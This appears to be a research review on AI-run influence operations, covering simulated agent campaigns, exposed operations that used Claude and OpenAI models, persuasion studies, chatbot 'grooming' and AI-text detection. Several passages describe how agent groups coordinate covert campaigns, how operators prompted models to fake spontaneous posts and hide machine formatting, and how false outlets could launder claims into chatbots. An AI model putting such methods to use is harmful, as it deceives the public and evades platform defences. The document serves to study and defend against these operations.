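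Orlando and colleagues instead emphasise that just telling agents who shared their goal produced almost as much coordination as the strategy sessions did. This is true of the links, which were slightly denser with the list of names alone. It is less true of what the agents wrote and shared, since the list accounted for only 0.01 of the 0.05 rise in the similarity of their posts and 0.03 of the 0.08 rise in overlapping re-shares.

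Orlando and colleagues write that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix shows that the known-teammates instructions, besides listing teammates, also told agents to coordinate actively and called this "not optional". The condition therefore changed two things at once, and the study can't show what effect the names alone would have had. The agents worked out for themselves whom to support and how, so "emergent" is a fair description of their tactics, but not of their decision to cooperate.

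Better coordination brought the campaign only slightly more attention. Ordinary agents shared its posts more often but did not comment more, and the attention was spread no more evenly across the audience. The paper reports that the hashtag spread faster when the agents were better organised, but it found no significant difference in how long ordinary agents took to adopt it after first meeting a campaign agent.

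A larger test had 500 agents, including 100 campaign agents, and ran for 300 rounds. Each agent had a 4 percent chance of acting in any round, so it acted about 12 times on average. Density was much lower, at 0.028 with the goal only, 0.044 with known teammates and 0.048 with strategy sessions, but it still rose in the order expected if more information helps. Overlap in re-shares rose from 0.28 to 0.32 to 0.40 across the same conditions. Orlando and colleagues apparently ran this version only once per condition, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any small difference.

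The results also depended on the model. When the researchers tried smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the agents often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. Olejnik's earlier study of persona fidelity found that a small model can keep to a political persona in a single reply, but running a campaign is apparently harder.

### What "fully autonomous" meant in IO Factory

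Olejnik and colleagues went further and simulated a whole campaign, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. One of them announced the work in August 2026 in a TechLetters post, *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*.

The researchers decided what the campaign should change, in which direction and within what limits. They also fixed a sequence of ten phases, including designing a message, publishing it, relaying it through other accounts, amplifying it and adapting it. A control program decided which actions the agents could take in each phase and when the phase was complete. Within those limits, a manager agent privately guided the campaign agents, and each of them chose its own actions and wrote its own posts. The manager never posted, but it could revise its guidance or return to an earlier phase if the results were poor.

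The agents were therefore "fully autonomous" in choosing their messages and individual actions, but they did not choose the goal or plan the campaign, and the simulator supplied their accounts. A real operator would have to register accounts, keep them open and pay for hosting.

The main experiments had 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 campaign agents running on Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google that anyone can download. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to reduce trust in public institutions. The researchers compared 13 runs of each campaign with 13 matching runs without campaign agents.

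The simulated users did not decide for themselves whether a post had changed their minds. After a user saw a post, a language model acting as judge rated it, and a formula calculated the change in that user's opinion:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge found the post, *τ* is the user's trust in its source and *u* is how readily that user changes. *r* falls each time the user sees the same post again, and *λ* is a rate that the researchers set for the topic. *d* is the direction in which the post pushes, and *γ* is the judge's confidence in its reading. Because the formula multiplies these values, doubling a user's trust in the source doubles the post's effect, and a post has no effect on a user with no trust in its source.

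All three opinions moved in the intended direction. After subtracting the change in the runs without a campaign, trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points on a scale from 0 to 10, support for eating insects rose by 0.132, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. These are small shifts for a campaign with one agent for every ten users. They also result partly from the formula, which moves opinion whenever users see enough relevant posts from sources they trust. Gemma apparently both wrote the posts and rated how persuasive they were, which could have inflated the ratings.

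By the end, only 1 percent of the simulated users' posts mentioned eating insects and 2.9 percent mentioned trust in Russia, although the two opinion scores had risen by almost the same amount. In the other campaign, 43 percent of posts concerned public institutions. The researchers did not measure this share in the runs without a campaign, so it is unclear how much the campaign contributed.

The most useful test of autonomy would compare agents that choose their own actions with a script that publishes the same number of posts, but Olejnik and colleagues compared a campaign with no campaign. Their experiment therefore shows that software can carry a simulated campaign through all its phases, but it can't show whether the agents' freedom made the campaign more effective.

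In the paper, the run with 100,000 users shows only that the software can operate at that size, and the tests with other families of models are preliminary. The paper also says that its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness". TechLetters goes further, reporting that larger runs with up to 100,000 users gave results consistent with the smaller ones and that the system works across different families of models.

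### Does a group of agents need a leader?

In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) placed 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones on a simulated platform to spread false stories from a collection of real-world fake news. They compared groups in which a leader followed the campaign's progress and assigned tasks with groups in which each agent decided for itself which of its partners' posts to support. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

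The leaderless groups won more likes and re-shares from ordinary agents. Ren and colleagues think this is because a leader made its followers behave alike, whereas independent agents tried more approaches and found more that worked. A single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, but groups of more than ten increased it, even when the researchers held total activity constant. Adding more agents increased the spread further, but by less each time.

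The "leaderless" agents still had information that identified them as members of a malicious group, set out its goal and let them recognise one another's posts. They also had a shared record of the group's progress and could read their partners' reflections on what had worked. When the researchers removed these shared reflections, the group did less harm. An operator who wanted the same results would have to write and maintain the software behind this system instead of giving the agents orders.

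This seems to conflict with the results of Orlando and colleagues, whose agents got somewhat more re-shares from ordinary users when a central agent summarised their strategy. But that agent collected the group's suggestions and did not assign tasks, and the two studies used different models and goals. Together they suggest that agents benefit from sharing what they have learned, but they don't settle whether central control helps.

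Ren and colleagues also tested how the group responded to a platform's defences, which belongs with the other research on what platforms can do.

### From a simulated platform to a real one

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a study of whether simulated societies behave like human ones, offers six criteria for judging these experiments. The agents should have varied profiles, respond to what other agents actually do and remember earlier events. They should not receive instructions that produce the expected result, or be able to recognise the experiment. The researchers should compare the outcome with data about real people.

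Of the 576 studies in its audit, 91 percent failed at least one test and 14 passed all six. The researchers also repeated five earlier experiments with better designs. In one of the original experiments, agents were instructed to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views, and false news was then reported to spread. Without that instruction, the share of agents that ended up believing the false story fell from 56 to 33 percent. The repeat used an old version of GPT-3.5, so newer models might give different figures, but it shows that one line of instructions can produce an effect that appears to come from agents interacting.

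Whether the order to coordinate in the study by Orlando and colleagues is the same mistake depends on what the study is used to show. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts research that is only about how a group of machines behaves. The campaign agents represent machines, and a real operator would certainly tell them the goal and probably order them to work together. Their behaviour is therefore reasonable evidence of what such agents would do for an operator, but not of what they would do if nobody told them to cooperate.

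The ordinary agents represent people, so the principles apply to them in full. All three studies gave these agents varied profiles and let them respond to others. Orlando and colleagues drew their profiles from real Twitter users, but the agents may not share posts for the same reasons those users would. The researchers plan to base later simulations on data from confirmed influence operations. Until somebody compares the agents' behaviour with that of real people, the audience results are guesses about how people would react.

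The simulated audience in the coordination study may also have been too receptive, because the same model wrote the campaign's posts and decided whether ordinary users would share them. A model may respond well to text that resembles its own, and in Roytburg and Ippolito's networks the choice of model affected how much response a post got.

The simulated platforms also removed the problem that real operators have found hardest, getting anyone to see their material. Orlando and colleagues' simulation had 50 accounts, and its recommendation system showed each agent up to 100 posts a round, half of them picked at random from accounts the agent did not follow. A new false outlet on X does not get that exposure. There was no moderation, so no campaign agent lost its account, and there was no flow of competing news to draw the audience away. One account in five belonged to the campaign, compared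 with about one in ten in the two other studies.

Orlando and colleagues accept most of this. They say their results offer "comparative insights across coordination regimes", not estimates of real impact. Olejnik and colleagues say much the same about their own results and want people to check the judge model's ratings.

Two of the researchers behind the coordination study have since argued for a stricter rule. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) says that a claim from a simulation should go no further than is supported by tests of whether it survives small changes in design. In one test, GPT-5.2 played a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Changing only the layout of the agent's description, not its meaning, moved the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points.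 The same change moved another model's rate by one point.

That result is a concern for research on coordination because cooperation is what changed. The main results of Orlando and colleagues come from one model and one hashtag, with a single set of instructions for each condition. By the standard Ye and colleagues propose, these results justify further investigation but not yet predictions or platform policy. The larger differences, such as the rise in links between agents that knew their teammates, are more likely to persist if the instructions are reworded than the 0.01 difference in the similarity of their posts.

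### A network of false outlets

None of these experiments tested a network of false news outlets run as one system. Their agents were social media accounts that wrote short posts for a few dozen or a few hundred rounds, whereas a network of outlets has to publish articles for months and keep each outlet's identity separate.

Some of the findings probably apply to fake news outlets too. An operator who gave each outlet's agent a list of its sister outlets could expect the agents to cite and promote one another without a schedule. That would automate attribution laundering, since a claim could pass through several outlets without anyone planning the route. IO Factory has a phase for relaying material this way, but between accounts on one platform rather than between websites that claim to be independent.

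Other findings suggest that such a network would have trouble looking independent. The campaign agents' posts were more alike than those of ordinary users, and became even more alike when the agents held strategy sessions. Such similarity is plausible among fans of a candidate but suspicious among newspapers in different countries, particularly if they also share one model's habits of wording.

Coordination would also be harder for LKM because it supported opposing sides in different places, while every group in these experiments had consistent goals. Agents that learn from each other's successes might gradually start repeating one client's messages in another client's outlet. An operator could prevent this by keeping the outlets' memories separate, but would then lose the shared learning that made Ren and colleagues' groups effective.

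A script would be cheaper and more predictable than self-directed agents for much of what the exposed networks did. It can publish 70 articles at once and have hundreds of accounts share them. Agents would be more useful when something unexpected happens, such as a breaking story or a sudden loss of accounts, because they could respond without waiting for a person. They could also make mistakes that no one would catch. If outlets use each other as sources, one could publish an invented detail and find it days later in another outlet's report, and its agent would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

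## Do false outlets reach people and change their minds?

One resident of Tarnbridge, the invented town in the earlier example, might scroll past the *Watchman*'s post about bus fares. Another might believe it but vote as before, a third might turn against the council, and a fourth might stop trusting local papers. Researchers need different evidence for each outcome. A view count shows at most that a post appeared on someone's screen. To find out whether people believed it or changed their minds, researchers have to question them or follow what they do next. They also have to measure trust in real news separately, because it can fall even among people who never believed a false story.

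### How far the exposed operations spread

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published ratings for at least 13 influence operations on the Breakout Scale.

| Category | Operations | Main route to an audience |
|---|---|---|
| One | Political posts in Kenya | Fake accounts on one platform |
| Two | LKM's 70 sites; Malaysia Pulse; Stop News; "Nine emdash Line"; a network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Their own sites, accounts and channels |
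| Three | The Bangladeshi videos; the Burke Institute; campaigns by three Iranian state bodies; a campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates | Accounts and channels on several platforms |
| Four | Radio Lengo Songo; the invented Iranian freelancers' articles | A radio station; established websites |
| Five | Dark Clark | Schools, newspapers and a politician |

The Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous public comment. Anthropic found that the posts reached no real people. The Emirati campaign, which targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, had about 300 fake influencer accounts but did not get beyond Category Three. "Nine emdash Line" was a small network that attacked pro-democracy figures in Hong Kong, among others. The security company Anvilogic notes that OpenAI saw little authentic engagement with it.

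Ten of the 13 operations stayed in Category Three or below. The other three all reached the public through organisations that already had an audience. OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, Bot Mutiny reports. The 13 operations may have done better than usual, since few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

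The comparison is partly circular, though, because the scale ranks anything the mainstream media carry in a higher category, whatever the size of the audience. Johnson reports that the Iranian freelancers' articles often drew few comments or reactions.

The network linked to the Iranian opposition group shows the opposite problem, that a television channel with a large audience can rank below an article that hardly anyone read. The network had television, satellite and shortwave radio as well as social media, but Anthropic put it in Category Two because these were the movement's own media and Anthropic saw no spread beyond them.

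### What a broadcaster adds

Anthropic concludes that operations reached the widest real audiences when state media carried their content. Radio Lengo Songo, the Russian-run station in the Central African Republic, is the case it rates highest. Many people in the country rely on radio for news.

The organiser also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian state media group's training programme for foreign journalists. Listeners would have heard Russian state material as part of ordinary national programming, with no unfamiliar web address or new account to check.

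The organiser told Claude to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to avoid formatting that would make the text look machine-written. Formatting would have mattered for the Telegram posts but much less on air, where listeners hear a presenter read the script.

Anthropic gives no audience figures for the station, which had been broadcasting for years before Claude existed, so most of its reach is due to the station itself rather than to Claude. Claude may have let the organiser produce more scripts with less work, but nobody has published a comparison of the station's output or audience before and after the organiser began using it.

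Four accounts used Claude to produce material for Russian state media, and Anthropic matched some of Claude's text with what the outlets published. One Telegram post on a channel associated with Sputnik Moldova had about 2,090 views. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text exactly. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet also used Claude to write tickers, captions and voice-over scripts, and at least one piece of this material aired.

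An established outlet doesn't guarantee a large audience for every item. The 2,090 views are fewer than the average of about 5,100 for newsreader videos from Stop News, an invented brand. The advantage of state media lies more in regular access to many channels, including broadcast channels that a new website can't get onto. Anthropic did not rate this case on the Breakout Scale and could not determine how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

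The former Sputnik Moldova editor among these users also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Sandu's party won a majority, so the claims did not decide the election. They may still have changed some votes, but nobody knows how people would have voted without them.

### Does AI-written propaganda persuade?

In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* listed writing long persuasive arguments among the abilities that language models might develop. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, could already do this.

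Researchers took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. They then showed 8,221 American adults an original article, a GPT-3 version or no article, and asked whether they agreed with the propaganda's main claim. Of those who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read an original and 43.5 percent of those who read a GPT-3 version.

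GPT-3's articles therefore produced a rise of 19 points, about five-sixths of the 23-point rise from the originals. Under some conditions, they matched the originals when a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles. The operators described earlier could easily do either.

The effects are large partly because of what the study measured. Many of the claims concerned foreign affairs, on which few Americans have firm views, and people answered immediately after reading. It is also much easier to persuade someone that a claim is probably true than to change their vote. The study did not test how long the effects lasted.

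The best evidence from a working false outlet concerns DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia and to John Mark Dougan, the American fugitive behind CopyCop. It mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's technology to rewrite them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the switch as a natural experiment in *Generative propaganda*. After the switch, the site's output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

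DCWeekly produced many more articles at roughly the same quality, but this doesn't show that AI makes propaganda more persuasive. The comparison can't completely isolate the model's effect, because the news changed between the two periods and the operators may have changed other things at the same time. It also doesn't measure how many people visited the site.

*Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), describes a similar pattern across several campaigns. The campaigns that Graphika and others studied had become faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected generative AI to make influence operations more sophisticated. The report's subtitle calls the campaigns' output "AI slop".

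A more powerful model might not make a single article much more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 short messages, written by 24 models about ten political issues, on 25,982 Americans. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. CopyCop may therefore lose little persuasive power by running a small model on its own machines.

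### Articles and conversations

All of these experiments tested articles or messages that people read once. Conversations can have larger effects, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses research in which conversations with AI shifted people's preferences between candidates. In the best-known example, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points.

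In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with AI to 200-word messages. Depending on the model, the conversations were 41 or 52 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

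These figures are hard to apply to false outlets, because readers can't argue with a news site and the participants in these studies had agreed to spend several minutes talking to a machine. Amplifier accounts that reply to people resemble the study conditions more closely, but they have to start the conversation themselves and may get no answer.

One group of researchers released covert AI accounts among real users on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose threads Olejnik also used. The experiment stopped after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* later analysed the archived comments. More than two-thirds of them adopted an identity or appealed to one, and nearly all claimed some form of authority. The AI accounts relied more on outside sources and less on personal experience than people arguing on the same forum did. The analysis did not measure how often the accounts succeeded in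 persuading people.

### From the laboratory to a real audience

Experiments guarantee that people read the text, whereas false outlets first have to attract readers. A rough estimate of how many people an article persuades is

persuaded readers ≈ V × a × e,

where *V* is the number of views, *a* is the share of views that come from people who read the article and don't already agree with it, and *e* is the share of those readers whom it persuades.

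The Telegram post with 2,090 views would have persuaded about 400 people if every view came from a new, open-minded reader and the post was as effective as GPT-3's propaganda in the experiment (an *e* of 0.19). If only one view in ten came from such a reader, the number falls to about 40. People who follow a Sputnik channel probably agree with much of it already, so the lower figure is more realistic. An operator can raise *V* far more than a better model can raise *e*, which is why distribution matters so much.

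Evidence from a real campaign is consistent with this. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in 2016*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 1,500 Americans whose Twitter feeds may have contained the agency's posts before that year's election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and these users were mostly strong Republicans, who would have needed little persuading to vote for Trump.

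That study covered one platform and could have missed small effects, and the posts came from people rather than language models. But concentrated exposure would also be a problem for an AI-written outlet, because people who choose to follow a partisan outlet tend to share its politics. Publishing more articles won't change that unless they reach different people.

### Does looking like a newspaper help?

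People tend to distrust outlets they have never heard of. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked almost 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Participants generally trusted mainstream outlets much more than hyperpartisan and fake ones, in large part because the latter were unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity also lowered trust in some real outlets with high standards.

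Invented outlets have this disadvantage too, but a local name such as the *Tarnbridge Courier* may reduce it if Tom Rosenstiel is right that people trust even local papers they don't know.

Readers may not pay much attention to an outlet's name. *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) found that displaying publisher information prominently with headlines hardly changed how accurate people judged them to be. A headline from an unreliable site often looks implausible on its own, so the name adds little. By the same reasoning, readers may believe a plausible headline even when they don't recognise the outlet. If so, they would be more likely to believe LKM's rewritten news stories than the Bangladeshi operator's invented ones.

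Getting readers to the site is harder. In *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism*, Moore, Dahlke and colleagues (2023) combined a survey with browsing records to study visits to more than 1,000 sites that imitated American local news. They estimated that about 4 percent of adults visited at least one during the 2020 election. That is several million people, but a visit can be a single click. These sites had also been running longer than LKM's network, and their American owners could advertise them.

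Readers may also discount a story if they know that AI wrote it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested this with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. When headlines were labelled as AI-generated, people rated them as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false".

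A label has less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Most people believed the label, but it didn't significantly change how far the message moved their opinions.

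The two results are compatible because readers have to rely on the source to judge whether an event happened, but can weigh an argument for a bus subsidy without knowing who made it. An AI label would therefore probably make readers doubt an outlet's news reports more than its opinion columns. It could also mislead readers about LKM's rewritten stories, which were often based on genuine reporting.

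False outlets don't label themselves. These experiments measure how readers respond to a label, not how they respond when they see an invented reporter's byline and assume the reporter exists.

### Writing for chatbots

Some operators may not need human visitors, because chatbots can repeat what a false outlet publishes. This can happen if the outlet's articles were in the chatbot's training data or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web to answer a question. The person who asked would get the claim in the chatbot's words and might not look at the source. Researchers call deliberate attempts to get chatbots to repeat such claims "LLM grooming".

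*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a possible example. A marketing firm working for the Israeli government created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, all without bylines. Few people could read that much, and Orr Bueno says the reports were apparently meant to influence search engines and AI assistants. The blogger who wrote about The Editorial, the site with the false story about Alabama newspapers, suspected a similar motive.

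Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that US officials also fear rival states could groom chatbots to make disinformation look more legitimate in AI-assisted searches. Drozdiak's sources did not know whether foreign actors were using such AI tactics against the midterms at the time.

The most prominent test concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages and have few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, as someone who assumed it was true, and as someone trying to spread it, so only a third of the questions were neutral.

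Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They asked four popular chatbots about the network's claims. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often to point out that they were unreliable. Most of these references came in answers about narrow subjects that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such a gap a data void and think it explains the references better than successful grooming does.

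The two audits used different questions and different chatbots, so neither figure is the true rate. NewsGuard's figure is closer to what happens when someone looks for a particular falsehood. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions, although a person who has just seen a false story may well ask a leading question. Both audits date from 2025, and companies have since changed their models and search systems.

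If data voids are the main cause, 100 reports on a subject newspapers cover thoroughly would have little effect, while ten on a fisheries dispute between two small countries could have much more. A new fabrication also creates a data void for a few hours or days, until fact-checkers publish something about it.

An incident in Texas may be an example of false claims reaching people through chatbots. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The case shows that even major companies' chatbots sometimes repeat false claims, but not how often. A chatbot can also repeat claims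 from one widely discussed video without having learned anything from a network of obscure sites.

### Can an operation matter without persuading anyone?

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, and asks whether those campaigns change public opinion. On the evidence above, most invented outlets probably have not changed it, because so few people saw them. People often reply that changing opinions is the wrong test.

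Clemson University researchers, including Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who both worked on the DCWeekly study, found that fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, moved from social media into Google searches. The stories came from Storm-1516, the Russian operation that also targeted France. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead aim to change what they talk about.

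A search is better evidence than a view, because someone has to notice a story and want to know more. But people search for different reasons. One person may want more details about Zelenskyy's supposed mansion, while another wants to find out whether it exists and may end up trusting the story less. Either way, the operation has taken some of their attention, and a campaign against Ukraine could benefit if readers keep discussing Zelenskyy's honesty instead of the war.

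False outlets might also reduce people's trust in the news. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,735 Americans, in which the share of false headlines people saw ranged from 17 to 83 percent. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. They did not become worse at telling true headlines from false, but they became more overconfident in their ability to do so.

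This finding is the best support for the worry about volume, since trust fell without people believing more falsehoods. But even the lowest dose in the experiment was about one headline in six, seen in a single sitting. Few people's feeds contain that high a share, and none of the networks exposed so far came close to supplying that much of anyone's news.

People can trust a real newspaper less and still read it more. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung to show some of its readers how hard it is to distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. Those readers trusted the news less, including the newspaper itself, but their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5 percent in the following days, and they were slightly more likely to still be subscribers months later. When people know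 that fakes are common, they may place more value on a source that checks its facts. But these people already read a respected national paper, and people without one might give up on the news.

The worry about volume, like the worry about persuasion, is weaker if nobody reads the articles. LKM's articles could have harmed trust in real news only if people saw them, if chatbots or search engines passed them on, or if people heard about the network and began to doubt genuine local papers.

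The third route means that exposing an operation can produce some of the effect it was meant to have. Thomas Rid, who studies information warfare at Johns Hopkins University, described on the Lawfare Podcast a "weird constructivist feedback loop" in which collective fear of influence operations helps attract more players into the business. Contractors can sell a service more easily when their clients believe it works. The Iranian freelancers' operators and Dark Clark both exaggerated their results in internal reports, so the clients may know less about the real effect than outside investigators.

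The Breakout Scale can add to this problem. Fact-checks and official denials are useful evidence that a claim has spread, and they contributed to Dark Clark's high rating. But a government that denies every fake clip gives the operators something to show their superiors. This is a reason for governments to respond in proportion to a story's audience, while still speaking up about fabricated recordings that people are already sharing.

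The sceptical reading fits the exposed networks of invented websites better, at least for direct effects on the public. It fits Storm-1516, which reached large audiences, less well, as it does a state-backed radio station that people hear every day. Wack and colleagues' DCWeekly study suggests that an operator who finds a way to reach readers can use AI without making the articles less persuasive.

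### Measurements that would help

A count of articles is a poor measure of harm. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, include "exposure-weighted accuracy" among the indicators they propose, which gives more weight to content that more people see. A simple version is

A = Σ vᵢaᵢ / Σ vᵢ,

where *vᵢ* is the number of people who saw item *i*, and *aᵢ* is 1 if the item is accurate and 0 if it isn't. The symbol Σ means "add up over all the items".

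Suppose a false network publishes 9,000 inaccurate articles with ten readers each, while real newspapers publish 100 accurate ones with 10,000 readers each. Only about 1 percent of the articles are accurate, but *A* is about 0.92, because accurate articles account for a million of the 1.09 million readings. A platform could calculate *A* from its own records if it excluded views by fake accounts, but outsiders usually can't. The measure would also miss an outlet that slants the news without printing anything false, so someone would have to score selection and framing separately.

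To measure persuasion, researchers need to compare similar people who did and did not see a real operation's content. Once a platform has identified a network, it could hide the network's posts from a random half of the users who would otherwise see them, and survey both halves later. If their opinions differed, the network had persuaded people. If their opinions were the same but the exposed half trusted named local newspapers less, that would support the volume and trust argument, which currently lacks support. If neither opinions nor trust differed, the result would favour the sceptics, provided the study was large enough to detect a small effect.

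Such an experiment would require the platform to keep showing half the group posts it knows are deceptive, which is hard to justify during an election. Researchers could instead ask a panel of volunteers to share their feeds and answer regular surveys, as Eady and colleagues did. This avoids the ethical problem, but people who follow a false outlet differ from those who don't in ways that a survey may not capture. A panel of a few thousand might also include only a handful of people who had ever seen one of LKM's sites.

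Auditors could test chatbots by repeatedly asking each one questions that people really ask and recording its sources each time. They could then repeat the test after a false network goes offline. If the false answers persisted when the chatbot could no longer find the sites through search, the claims had probably entered the model during training or spread to other websites. If the answers improved at once, the chatbot had been getting the claims through search, which a company can correct much faster than it can retrain a model.

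## How can a false outlet be detected?

An outlet is false because of what it conceals, and no single test measures concealment. Investigators can examine the outlet's text, the behaviour of its accounts and the links between them, its website's infrastructure, and whether its staff and address exist. A text detector may show that a model wrote an article, and a shared hosting account may show that two sites have one operator, but honest publishers also use AI and own several sites.

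### How AI-text detectors work

Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Pangram, which Johnston used on Acutus, works this way. Its developer also looks for human texts that Pangram wrongly flags as AI and adds them to the training data.

Other detectors use the token probabilities that a language model calculates when it writes. They run a finished text through a model and measure how surprising each token was. For a text of T tokens, the average surprise is

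S = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

AI text tends to have a low surprise score, S, because the model that wrote it mostly chose probable tokens. But S also depends on the subject, since a report of a strange event contains surprising sentences whether a person or an AI writes it. Binoculars, a freely available detector, corrects for this by dividing the text's S under one model by a measure of how surprising a second model's predictions for the same passage are under the first. A low ratio suggests that an AI wrote the text.

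This method can fail on famous texts. In *DeGenTWeb*, a study of websites filled with AI text, Binoculars led He and Govindan (2026) to misclassify a site hosting the Bible, which language models predict easily because it appears so often in their training data.

Every detector produces a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (human texts wrongly flagged) but misses more AI-generated texts.

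### Tests on articles and short posts

The best detectors make few mistakes on full-length news articles. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an audit independent of the detector companies, tested detectors on 300 human news articles and matching articles by each of four AI models. Pangram flagged less than 0.1 percent of the human articles as AI-written and missed at most 0.3 percent of any one model's articles. GPTZero flagged 1 percent and missed up to 1.7 percent. An older free detector flagged 78 percent of the human articles, so a claim that "an AI detector" flagged something means little unless it names the detector. The audit set each detector's threshold using the same texts it tested the detector on, so error rates on new articles would probably be higher.

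Old newspaper articles provide a larger test of false positives, because no language model could have written them. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) ran detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017. Binoculars correctly classified 99.96 percent of them as human-written, GPTZero 99.88 percent and Fast-DetectGPT 97.03 percent. This means Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged about 500 articles, compared with about seven for Binoculars.

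*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found that the AI-text detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts, including news articles. The test was small, so these perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5 percent of human texts as AI would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

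General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works at Pangram.

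AI rewrites of human articles are harder to recognise than texts written entirely by AI, which matters because the French agency LKM and Malaysia Pulse both rewrote real journalism. On a smaller sample, the leading commercial models recognised 96 to 99 percent of texts written entirely by AI, but only 77 to 81 percent of those in which a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose. Some of these edits changed only a few words, so the figure for thorough rewrites may be higher.

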